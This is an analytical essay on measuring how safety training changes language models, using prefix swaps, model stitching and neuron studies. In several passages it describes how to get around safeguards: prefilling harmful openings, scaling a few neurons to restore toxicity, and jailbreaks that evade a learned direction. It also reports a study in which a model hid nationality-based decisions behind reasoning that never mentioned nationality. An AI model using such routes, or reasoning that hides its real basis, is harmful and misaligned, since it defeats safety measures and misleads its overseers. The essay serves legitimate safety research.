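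Sampling one continuation for each of 25 prefixes gives the same average toxicity, in expectation, as sampling 25 continuations of one prefix. The expected maximum toxicity is higher with 25 prefixes, because different prefixes offer more chances of a very toxic continuation. Using 25 prefixes with one continuation each is also closest to the standard test. With the 1,199 prompts that Yang and colleagues used, four runs of this size need 119,900 short continuations, a modest amount of computing for a model such as Llama-3.1-8B. If the models always choose their most probable token, as in that study, each prompt has only one prefix per model, so there is nothing to average within prompts.

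The direct effect excludes only the effect of changes to the first $k$ tokens. After this prefix, the detoxified model chooses its own tokens, and each becomes context for those that follow. A direct effect at $k=1$ could therefore still come largely from a more civil second and third token. At $k=0$ there is no prefix, so the whole effect counts as direct. If the direct effect shrinks quickly as $k$ grows, training mostly changed how replies begin. If it stays large at $k=20$, the detoxified model also behaves differently well into a reply that the original model began.

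Comparing the two models one token at a time on identical text entirely removes the effect of differences in context. Wang and colleagues do this for a model before and after reinforcement learning, measuring how far the two versions' next-token probabilities differ at each position. This isolates the effect of the weights at each step, but small differences in these probabilities don't translate simply into the toxicity of a finished reply, so it works best to measure both.

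The tester can apply the same four runs to written reasoning by swapping the reasoning between models and scoring only the final answer. Earlier turns in a conversation are harder to swap, because a user's second message responds to one particular reply and may make no sense after another. Messages written in advance to fit any reply avoid that problem but make the conversation somewhat less realistic.

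#### A published case with mathematics as the outcome

Wang and colleagues made all four runs with Olmo-3-7B, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The untrained version solved 41.7% of problems when it continued its own openings and 77.7% when it continued the trained version's. The trained version solved 43.7% from the untrained version's openings and 75.1% from its own. Training therefore raised accuracy on these problems by 33.4 percentage points, almost entirely through the change in openings. This gain is the sum of a pure direct effect of 2.0 points, a pure indirect effect of 36.0 and an interaction of −4.6.

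That result may not hold even for other reasoning models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning, found that forcing a model to begin with "Alright" recovered part of the gain from training but left a substantial gap. No published study appears to have done all four runs with a detoxified model.

### An invented example

Suppose the four runs gave these average toxicity scores, which are invented:

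| | Original model's prefix, $C_0$ | Detoxified model's prefix, $C_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original model continues | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Detoxified model continues | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The total effect is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. The pure direct effect is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, because the detoxified model writes much less toxic text than the original model when both continue the original model's openings. The pure indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15, because the original model writes more civil text when it continues the detoxified model's openings. These two effects add up to −0.35, which is larger in magnitude than the total effect, so the interaction is +0.05.

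The positive sign means that the two routes remove some of the same toxicity. A civil opening leaves less toxicity for the changed weights to remove, so the direct share depends on the order of subtraction. If the weights change first, they account for 0.20 of the 0.30 drop, or 67%. If the prefix changes first, the weights account for only the drop from 0.35 to 0.20, or 50%. A careful report would therefore give all four scores.

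The interaction also depends on the scale. In the example, changing the weights multiplies toxicity by 0.6 and changing the prefix multiplies it by 0.7. If these effects multiplied together, the score with both changes would be 0.50 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, close to the 0.20 in the table. So the +0.05 doesn't necessarily mean the two changes are reinforcing or counteracting each other inside the model, and may arise only because a low score has less room to fall.

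Sampling error matters more for the interaction than for the total, because the interaction combines four averages and the total only two. If each average had an independent standard error of 0.01, the total would have a standard error of about 0.014 and the interaction one of 0.02. The 95% interval for the interaction would then run from about 0.01 to 0.09. Using the same prompts in every run usually reduces this error. The intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, since continuations of the same prompt resemble each other.

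### When users change what they type

A tester cannot rerun the same user with the other model, so measuring how detoxification changes people's prompts requires a randomised deployment, in which some users get the original model and others the detoxified one. Comparing logs from before and after a release would not be enough, because the users, their purposes and the news they discuss may have changed in the meantime. Once the prompts are collected, the tester can give every prompt to both models, so the crossed runs are as easy as before.

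Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to one of three systems and asked them to reproduce a target picture in ten attempts. People using the newer DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using the older DALL-E 2. The researchers later ran both groups' prompts on both models at the same time, so that changes to the models in the meantime could not distort the comparison. They scored how closely each image resembled the target.

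People with DALL-E 3 did better by 0.0164 on this scale. Giving the old prompts to the new model produced a gain of 0.0084, about 51% of the total, and switching to the new prompts supplied nearly all the rest. Jahani and colleagues therefore conclude that about half the gain came from the model and half from people adapting to it. But the new prompts improved the old model's images by only 0.0020, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the prompts are changed first, they account for 12% of the gain and the model for 88%. Most of what Jahani and colleagues attribute to the prompts is an interaction, since longer descriptions help when the model can follow them. Their figure of one half is a fair estimate of how much of the gain would be lost if people with DALL-E 3 kept writing the old way, but not of how much better prompts could help without a better model.

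In the experiment's third group, another model rewrote the prompts before DALL-E 3 received them. This removed 58% of the advantage over DALL-E 2. The developer's software changed the text, so the rewriting was an extra treatment in the sense described above, not an adaptation by users.

A similar experiment on toxicity would be harder to run because each attempt at a picture started from scratch, while conversations build on earlier replies. The developer would also have to keep giving some users the more toxic model. It is also hard to guess how people would adapt. Some might give up trying to provoke the model, while a novelist who wants a foul-mouthed villain might add several sentences asking for one.

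### Changed representations and changed use of them

A large direct effect does not prove that training changed the model deeply, because a change to the last layer alone could produce it. A filter there that lowers the probability of every common insult would work after any prefix, including one written by the original model, so the four runs would show a large direct effect at every $k$. Han and colleagues achieved something close to this by altering only the output vectors. The number of tokens a change affects also doesn't determine how many layers it involves, since a change confined to the first few tokens of a reply could involve every layer.

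A second split addresses depth in the network. It keeps the weights as the treatment but takes the internal representation as the mediator. Give both models identical text, choose a layer $\ell$, and let $H_a$ be the contents of the residual stream after layer $\ell$ in model $a$. Then run $H_a$ into the *later* layers of model $b$, and write $Y(b,H_a)$ for the outcome. The same formulas now have new meanings:

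- $Y(0,H_1)-Y(0,H_0)$ is the effect of changed representations, as the original model's later layers use them.
- $Y(1,H_0)-Y(0,H_0)$ is the effect of changed use, when the later layers receive the original representations.
- The interaction is the remainder, which appears only when the detoxified model's later layers receive its own representations.

The invented example had a pure direct effect of −0.20, from 0.50 to 0.30, on the original model's prefixes. Two very different models could produce it:

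| Early layers | Later layers | Filter in the last layer | Change in the early layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Original | Detoxified | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Detoxified | Original | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Detoxified | Detoxified | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Researchers can distinguish these models by combining early and later layers, but not by using the four runs with prefixes. This is possible because detoxification doesn't change the network's architecture, so the later layers of one model can accept vectors from the other. The technique is called *model stitching*. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) describes a basic check of the setup: running a model's own activations back into itself must reproduce its normal output exactly.

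The tester should replace the residual stream at every position in the text, including the tokens that the combined network generates. Otherwise some information from the replaced layers gets through by another path. Replacing the stream everywhere is equivalent to building one network with one model's early weights and the other's later weights. For detoxification, the output vectors should count as part of the later layers. Zhou's main analysis uses the tuned model's output vectors in all four combinations, which is sensible for studying the layers but would hide a change like the one Han and colleagues made.

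If the combined network generates a longer continuation, its changed words become part of the context, so differences in the text again affect the output. A strict version therefore measures only the next token after identical text, for example the total probability of insulting words.

Locating the change requires swapping early activations in both directions between the original and tuned models. If the tuned model reverts to its old behaviour when it receives the original model's early activations, that would suggest the change lies in the early layers. However, Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, warn that the later layers may just be unable to overcome the old representations. The second swap therefore tests whether the tuned model's early activations produce the new behaviour in the original model.

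Zhou's results show how much can depend on the missing run. The study compared five models before and after training to follow instructions. It combined early representations and later layers from the two versions, and measured how much higher each combination scored the tuned model's next token than the original's. Scores were in *logits*, the raw values a network gives tokens before converting them to probabilities. Using the tuned model's later layers increased this difference by 2.44 logits when they received the tuned model's own early representations, but by only 0.76 when they received the original ones. Someone who measured only the larger number would credit the later layers with an effect that depended mostly on earlier ones. On maths prompts, OpenMath2, a model tuned for mathematics, showed no such dependence. Its later layers added 3.43 logits with the original representations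 and 3.28 with its own.

The answer also depends on where testers divide the network. All of the change counts as use if they divide it before the first layer, and nearly all of it counts as representation if they divide it after the last. Testers should therefore report results for many layers, as they should for many prefix lengths.

Even then, a change in the early layers may not be a change in how the model represents the prompt. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied how training after pretraining changed models' judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In the two models where successive stages of training could be compared, stitching suggested that the change came from the early layers. But from the middle of the network onwards, the change was carried by the activations at positions *after* the text, such as those of the question, rather than by the activations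 of the text itself. Early layers can therefore already be preparing an answer. For detoxification, a large effect of $H_1$ would show that the activations at layer $\ell$ matter, but the model might still represent the insult in the prompt exactly as before. Swapping activations at only some positions would help to show whether training changed how the model represents the prompt or how it prepares its answer.

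### Studies that treat the prompt as the cause

Most mediation studies of language models examine a single model. The treatment is a change to the prompt, and the mediators are parts of the network. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The model may be responding to an internal concept of toxicity or to something superficial, such as the mention of a particular group of people. Swapping activations between two prompts can help to tell which. *Weight Patching* (2026) contrasts the usual method, which compares two inputs in one model, with a study of training, which compares two models on the same input.

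Vig and colleagues introduced the usual design in a study of gender bias. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the activation it would have had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at the activation it had with "nurse". They found that a small part of the network accounted for much of the effect.

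In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) applied the same idea to six small open models. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differed by a few keywords. While a model processed the harmful request, they replaced some of its activations with those from the harmless one and checked whether its next-token probabilities moved towards those for the harmless request. Replacements in the late layers had the largest effect, and MLPs mattered more than attention. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful text arises mainly in late MLPs.

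That conclusion is stronger than the measure supports. Both a refusal and a harmful reply differ from the answer to a harmless request, so a replacement that moves the probabilities towards the harmless case may be preventing a harmful reply or turning a refusal into compliance. The study also does not show what safety training contributed. A part of the network can carry the effect of a toxic prompt equally well before and after training, in which case it matters for toxicity but does not explain the *fall* in toxicity.

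Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, addressed training more directly by measuring the prompt's effect before and after it. They tried two methods of reducing gender bias in GPT-2. One trained the model on text with gendered words swapped, and the other, *dropout*, switched off random parts of the network during training. On a measure like that of Vig and colleagues, the average total effect of changing the prompt across 169 professions fell from 2.865 to 2.046 with swapped genders and to 1.858 with dropout. Neurons in the first two layers, which in the paper's numbering include the word embeddings, changed the most.

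Other results in the same paper make it hard to interpret the fall as a reduction in bias. Dropout lowered the total effect most, yet on a separate test the model preferred stereotyped sentences slightly more often than before (57.6% vs. 56.9%). Fine-tuning GPT-2 to detect toxic comments, with no attempt to reduce bias, lowered the total effect much further, to 0.122. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that such fine-tuning may itself reduce bias. It may also have made the model worse at predicting words in general, so that changing the prompt affected its choice of pronoun less.

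Comparing a prompt's effect in two models measures effect modification. Let $x$ be the original prompt and $x'$ the altered one, and let effects be simple differences. Then

$$[Y(1,x')-Y(1,x)]-[Y(0,x')-Y(0,x)]=[Y(1,x')-Y(0,x')]-[Y(1,x)-Y(0,x)].$$

The left side is how much training changes the effect of the prompt, and the right side is how much the prompt changes the effect of training. Jeoung and Diesner express effects as proportions, so the equality doesn't hold exactly for their figures. Neither side divides the effect of training into parts. Measuring how much of the change in bias passed through the first two layers would require feeding the output of those layers in the debiased model into the remaining layers of the original model, and vice versa.

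## How much of the change runs through the text in the context?

The best evidence on whether safety training works through a reply's opening words comes from models trained to refuse dangerous requests, not from detoxified ones. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their chat versions. They gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated 68.6% of the original Llama's replies harmful and none of the chat version's. For Gemma, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%.

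The chat versions nearly always refuse in the same few words. Llama's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues therefore started the original models' replies with one of five stock refusals and let the models write the rest. Without any change to the weights, the original Llama's rate of harmful replies fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Refusals in ordinary text usually continue as refusals, and a model learns that pattern in pretraining.

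### Comparing two models token by token

Qi and colleagues then looked for the positions at which the two versions differ. They took harmful answers that a third model had written to the same requests, fed them to both versions, and compared the next-token probabilities at each position $t$. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_v \pi_1(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_1(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(v\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

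where $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the original model and the chat version. Suppose there were only two possible next words, one that starts a refusal and one that does not. If the chat version gave the refusal 95% and the original gave it 10%, the divergence would be about 2.0. If both gave it 95%, the divergence would be zero.

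For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Since both versions read identical text, the divergence at each position reflects the weights' direct effect on the next token. A small value late in a harmful answer means training barely changed how the model continues once that much of the answer is in its context.

Qi and colleagues say that most of training's KL "budget" goes to the first few tokens. That reading is slightly loose, because per-token divergences add up to the divergence between whole replies only when they are averaged over text the trained model wrote, and here a third model wrote it. The chat version would rarely produce these answers, so the divergences at later tokens describe its behaviour in contexts it seldom reaches on its own.

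### The run that is missing

The results for Llama fill three cells of the four-run design, one of them only roughly:

| | Original model's own opening | Refusal opening |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama continues | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% |
| Chat version continues | Not measured | 0% |

The top row approximates the pure indirect effect. A refusal opening alone lowers the harmfulness rate by 52 to 67 percentage points, out of a total effect of 68.6. The estimate is approximate because Qi and colleagues used one fixed phrase for every request, whereas the design requires openings sampled from the chat version for each request.

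The missing run would have the chat version continue the original model's own openings. Without it, the effect of the changed weights alone is unknown. If the result were 68.6%, the pure direct effect would be zero and the openings would account for essentially all of the change. If it were 0%, the changed weights would also be enough to produce the change by themselves, and a large positive interaction would reflect the overlap between the effects of the weights and the openings. The large indirect effect is compatible with either result.

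A related test makes the second extreme unlikely. The chat version of Llama produced harmful text in 42.1% of cases when the context already held the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it held the first 40. These rates can't go directly into the empty cell, because the openings all came from harmful answers by another model, while the original Llama's own openings also lead to harmless replies. Calculating a controlled direct effect would require the original model's rate of harmful text after the same five tokens.

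This may not apply to detoxification, for two further reasons. The chat versions were trained to follow instructions as well as to refuse, so the comparison reflects more than safety training. Also, the first words of a refusal determine the rest of the reply, but a paragraph that begins politely can still contain an insult later. I therefore expect openings to matter less for toxicity, but nobody seems to have measured this.

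### What the remedy changed

If training mostly affects the openings of answers because of the examples it uses, different examples should spread the effect further into the answer. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama further on 256 harmful requests. Half the examples were ordinary refusals. In the rest, the context contained between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model learned to break off and refuse from there. They also mixed in harmless instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its general behaviour.

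After this training, the model diverged much more from the original model at later positions. When it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. In a standard comparison of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against a fixed competitor fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

These differences of 39 points at five tokens and 53 at 40 are controlled direct effects of the additional training, because both models continued the same openings. The usual test could hardly have shown the improvement, since the chat version already refused almost every request when it wrote its own opening. The total effect can be near zero even when the direct effect is large in contexts that a model rarely reaches. However, the test openings were no longer than the ones in training, so the result provides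 little evidence about harmful text of other kinds or lengths.

### Why the first tokens change most

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to change the later tokens of a model's answer. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises what it would write after one.

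Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical argument. Once a refusal is under way, the original model can already predict much of the rest, and a model that is nearly certain of a token has little left to learn from it. Suppose the original model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Then the gradient of its next-token probabilities with respect to the weights, which determines how strongly training can shift them, is smaller than

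$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where $C$ bounds how sensitive the network's raw output scores are to its weights. At $\epsilon=0.01$ the factor multiplying $C$ is 0.14, so the training signal is weak. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the factor is 1, and the bound no longer implies any weakening.

That second case matters because Lyu and colleagues found average probabilities of around 0.5 at later positions in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probabilities rose sharply after the opening, as the argument requires, and the average may combine many near-certain tokens with many that had plausible alternatives. So the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the pattern to training signals that are concentrated early in the reply and weaken as it continues.

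Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is only part of the problem. At every position, a model tends to continue the text already there, and in their experiments a model could turn harmful well after it had begun to refuse. Any stretch of the reply can affect what follows it, so the first $k$ tokens are only one candidate mediator.

### Does the pattern hold for other training methods?

How far the change reaches into a reply depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies at each position. Standard DPO still suppressed tokens between positions 20 and 100, by an average of 3.3 on the study's scale, and training in stages raised this to 9.0. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, reports that the trained model diverged strongly from the original throughout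 the reasoning and the answer on safety questions, but very little on general questions.

In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the conversation and then a token that commits it to answering or refusing. The divergence between the trained model and an unaligned counterpart is still concentrated, but in a different place. It is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision, and fades afterwards. The assessment is the natural mediator here, and a test that swapped only the first five tokens would miss most of it.

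Experiments on mathematics show more directly that position is not the deciding factor. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning. The original model wrote the solution, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a set threshold. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition, changing about 38 tokens per solution (under 4%) raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. When the roles were reversed, 29 tokens chosen by the original model lowered the trained model's accuracy to about 8%.

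The models differed most near the start of a solution, but large differences also occurred throughout, and accuracy rose gradually with more substitutions. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that replacing about 4% of a weaker model's tokens, chosen where it disagreed most with a stronger model, worked better than replacing the entire first quarter of its solution.

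These results support the idea that a little text can carry a large effect of training, since the original weights generated more than 96% of the text in the successful solutions. They don't cleanly isolate the indirect effect, though, because the trained model had to process the text at every step to determine where to intervene, so its weights were in use even where it contributed no words. The changes were also much denser across the whole reply when the Alibaba team used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. A detoxified model trained on example text might therefore show a different split from one trained by reinforcement learning, even at the same toxicity score.

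A network can also represent that its reply is harmful without that representation governing the next word, so a small change in later tokens doesn't show that the representation is gone. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, to recognise harmful replies. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there, the probes detected the harm more clearly the further the reply had gone. The signal was much weaker at the reply's own last token.

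### Freezing the reasoning and changing the prompt

Reasoning written before an answer is a much longer mediator than a five-token opening. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, tested how much of a trained change passes through that reasoning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make the model recommend loans for Canadian applicants and reject Americans. The model followed that rule in about 99.5% of new cases, but its written reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The model would call the same small budget deficit a minor concern for a Canadian and a serious risk for an American.

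The researchers took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning did not mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning word for word, and had the model give its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Nearly all 1,200 would have reversed if the model had also reasoned afresh, so the prompt's direct effect accounts for only about 15 of almost 100 percentage points. The rest goes through the reasoning, alone or jointly with the prompt.

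We cannot tell from the pooled figure how much of the effect is an interaction. Let $p_A$ be the share of rejections that survive when an American applicant becomes Canadian, and $p_C$ the share of approvals that survive the opposite change. With the American prompt as the baseline and the total effect set to 1, the pure direct effect is $1-p_A$, the pure indirect effect is $p_C$, and the interaction is $p_A-p_C$. The interaction would be 0 if both shares were 85%, but 0.20 if $p_A$ were 95% and $p_C$ were 75%.

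Commenters on the study raised a serious objection to reading much into the 85%. The reasoning often ends by stating the conclusion, for instance that the applicant is likely to repay on time, and a model that has just written this will recommend approval almost automatically, whatever the prompt says. One commenter was surprised that the figure was only 85%. On this view, the model may decide early, based on nationality, and then use its own text as a record of that decision. The text formally mediates the effect, but the model need not have reached its answer by reasoning.

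The study's follow-ups fit the objection fairly well. When the model was free to add more reasoning after the frozen text, 75% of recommendations stayed the same. When the researchers kept only the first half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, about 37% did. The model wrote that second half with the new nationality in its context, so the 37% doesn't reflect only the prompt's direct effect. The estimate depends heavily on where one cuts the text.

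*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a finer-grained test that would help here, using a reasoning model that has seen a hint towards a wrong answer. The researchers move the first few sentences of the model's reasoning into a prompt without the hint, sample 100 continuations, and repeat with more sentences each time. The point where the answers shift towards the hinted one shows which part of the reasoning carries the hint's influence, and whether the shift comes before the reasoning states its conclusion. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) also applies mediation analysis to hints, and finds that reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint.

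A small direct effect is informative only if the total effect is large, as it was for the loans. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) held the reasoning fixed and added a wrong suggestion to the instructions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 82.6% on addition, but by about two points at most on its other tasks, as did DeepSeek-R1's on every task. When they instead replaced GPT-4's reasoning with random steps, its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication, but only from 68.8% to 68.3% on a set of logic puzzles. Neither the suggestion nor the reasoning made much difference on those puzzles, so the small direct effect there doesn't show that everything runs through the reasoning.

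The loan and hint experiments changed the prompt, not the weights, so they don't show how much of a fall in toxicity is caused by changes in the written reasoning. Measuring that requires swapping the reasoning between the original and the detoxified model.

### The same toxicity from a prompt and from training

An early study at Anthropic lowered toxicity by two routes and got much the same result. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, placed a long text before each input: 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. This changed the context and left the weights alone. They then trained a second model to behave without the text as the first behaved with it, a method they called *context distillation*. If $C$ is the fixed text, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$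 the model in training, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

with $X$ drawn from a large body of ordinary writing. This differs from training on the conversations themselves. A model that has the numbers 1 to 63 in its context expects 64 next. A model *trained* on that list does not begin its next text with 64, though it may pick up the counting sooner.

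Askell and colleagues tested both methods on 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Both lowered toxicity, by similar amounts in the larger models. On toxic prompts, the bigger reductions appeared only at around 12 billion parameters. However, people who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

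The similar scores are expected, because the loss trains the distilled model to match the prompted one. If the match were perfect, $p_\theta(X)$ would equal $p_0(X\mid C)$ after every possible prefix as well. Four runs with the distilled model would then give exactly the same numbers as four runs with the prompted one, even though only the distilled model's weights had changed. Telling the two apart would require looking at the activations or removing the developer's text. The four runs divide up a treatment's effect on what a model writes, but they can't show whether the treatment changed the weights or the prompt.

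### Prompt dependence is not an indirect effect

In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) set out to describe detoxification in terms of how much the model depends on its prompt. To detoxify two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B, they fine-tuned one copy of each on replies that argue against hateful remarks and trained another with reinforcement learning, using a hate-speech classifier for the reward. On 5,549 toxic prompts, fine-tuning reduced RedPajama's share of toxic completions from 0.13 to 0.09, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.10. Both methods reduced Falcon's share from 0.10 to 0.08.

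They then used gradients to estimate how sensitive each generated token was to each token of the prompt, an approach known as *feature attribution*. They scaled the scores to sum to 1 and computed their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i a_i\log a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the share of prompt token $i$. Entropy is high when the shares are even and low when a few tokens dominate. Fine-tuning spread the attribution more evenly over the prompt, while reinforcement learning barely altered it. Two methods with similar toxicity scores had left the models using their prompts differently.

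Entropy measures how evenly a model's reliance on the prompt is spread across tokens, not how strong that reliance is. If a model has a raw sensitivity of 4 to each token in a four-token prompt, the entropy is 1.39. A model with a sensitivity of 0.1 to each token has the same entropy because its shares are also equal, although the first model responds forty times as strongly. If one token has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. A model whose entropy rises after fine-tuning may therefore depend on its prompt more or less than before.

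Even an exact measure of total reliance on the prompt would not be an indirect effect, because fixed prompts cannot mediate the effect of training. The calculation also doesn't involve a crossed run or measure how toxicity responds. At most, a change in reliance suggests that the effect of training might vary between prompts. Part of the difference may also come from the replies themselves, because the fine-tuned models learned to comment on the user's remark as a whole. A sentence such as "The statement is offensive" plausibly draws on more of the prompt than one that responds to a single insult.

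### Do users write differently after a safety update?

Training could also affect a model's outputs through real users' prompts, if people change what they type once the model becomes more civil or refuses more often. No published study appears to have measured this. The closest evidence is still the experiment with image generators by Jahani and colleagues, in which the better model led people to write longer prompts.

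In that experiment, people adapted their prompts within a single session of at most 25 minutes, without knowing which model they had, and the difference in prompt length between the groups grew with each attempt. Those with the newer model were also more likely to refine their previous prompt than to start again. More and less skilled participants did not differ detectably in how much they benefited from adapting, though the experiment may have been too small to find a modest difference. If chatbot users adjust as quickly, prompts collected before a safety update could stop being representative of what users send within days. But the participants were offered a bonus for matching a picture well, so they had a clear reason to cooperate with the system, whereas someone whose request a detoxified model has just declined may not.

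## What changes inside the network when toxicity falls?

DPO can cut GPT-2's toxicity by more than half while barely changing any of its weights. Lee, Bai and colleagues found this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers and 4,096 MLP neurons per layer. They concluded that training leaves the neurons that promote insults intact and that the detoxified model activates them less. Later work has confirmed that the weights change very little, but has found that these neurons explain only a minor part of the fall in toxicity.

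### The toxic neurons stay in place

To find the neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe takes the residual stream at the last layer, averaged over all positions, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. It amounts to a direction $\mathbf{w}$ in activation space, and the further a text's activations lie along $\mathbf{w}$, the more toxic the probe rates the text. An active neuron pushes the model towards toxic text if $\mathbf{v}_i$, the vector it writes into the residual stream, points roughly along $\mathbf{w}$. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 neurons whose vectors align most closely with $\mathbf{w}$. Many of the top ones make obscenities more likely, and others do the same for words such as "idiots" or "hypocritical".

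These vectors do affect what the model writes. Subtracting a multiple of just one of them from the last layer lowered average toxicity on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. DPO lowered it to 0.208. Yet after DPO, all the weights, including the $\mathbf{k}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.)

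However, the toxic neurons' activations had dropped. Since $m_i=\phi(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})$ and $\mathbf{k}_i$ had barely changed, Lee and colleagues looked at $\mathbf{x}$, the residual stream that reaches the neuron. It had shifted in a consistent direction, away from the inputs that activate toxic neurons. They traced this shift to tiny changes in the vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ of many neurons in earlier layers.

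Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying a change of $-\mathbf{d}$ by a negative activation gives a contribution in the direction $+\mathbf{d}$. Each contribution is tiny, but thousands of neurons contribute at every token.

The toxic option is still among the detoxified model's likely next words. After "Holy", the original model's top choice is an obscenity. The detoxified model's top choice is "cow", but the same obscenity remains in fourth place.

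Lee and colleagues also restored the toxicity without any training. They multiplied the $\mathbf{k}_i$ of seven toxic neurons by ten, and the detoxified model's score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO. The scaling makes each neuron respond about ten times as strongly to inputs that already excited it, so the seven neurons must still have been firing, at least weakly, on many prompts after DPO. Lee and colleagues describe the scaling as enlarging the region of inputs that excites those neurons, which can't be quite right, because multiplying $\mathbf{k}_i$ by a positive number never changes whether $\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is positive.

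The experiment shows that scaling up a few neurons is enough to restore toxicity, but it does not show that DPO reduced toxicity by making those neurons less active. The same scaling would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic as well.

### How a small change can be selective

A tiny change in weights has to affect toxic text much more than other text, or the model would get worse at everything. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) suggested how this could work. They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with an object, much as "design a cycle" (safe) and "design a bomb" (unsafe) do. They taught small transformers to refuse the unsafe combinations using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning (which lowers the probability of unwanted answers).

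All three methods changed the MLP weights only slightly, and in a way that moved unsafe inputs towards the weights' *null space*, the set of vectors that a matrix turns into zero. A simplified case shows why a small change is enough. Suppose all unsafe inputs share a direction $\mathbf{u}$, of length 1, that safe inputs lack. Replace the weight matrix $W$ with

$$W'=W-(W\mathbf{u})\mathbf{u}^{\top}.$$

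Then $W'\mathbf{u}=0$, so the layer no longer passes on anything along $\mathbf{u}$. Any safe input $\mathbf{s}$ at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$ gives the same output as before, $W'\mathbf{s}=W\mathbf{s}$. Real inputs do not separate so cleanly into these two directions, and an unsafe request that lacks $\mathbf{u}$ would pass through as if it were safe. Jain and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, work this way.

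They also found that safe and unsafe inputs formed more separate clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 than in the pre-trained versions. But all of these models learned to refuse, and in the artificial language a refusal was a single fixed token. Writing the next sentence of a web page without an insult is a different task, and the null-space account may not apply to it.

### Do toxic neurons explain the fall?

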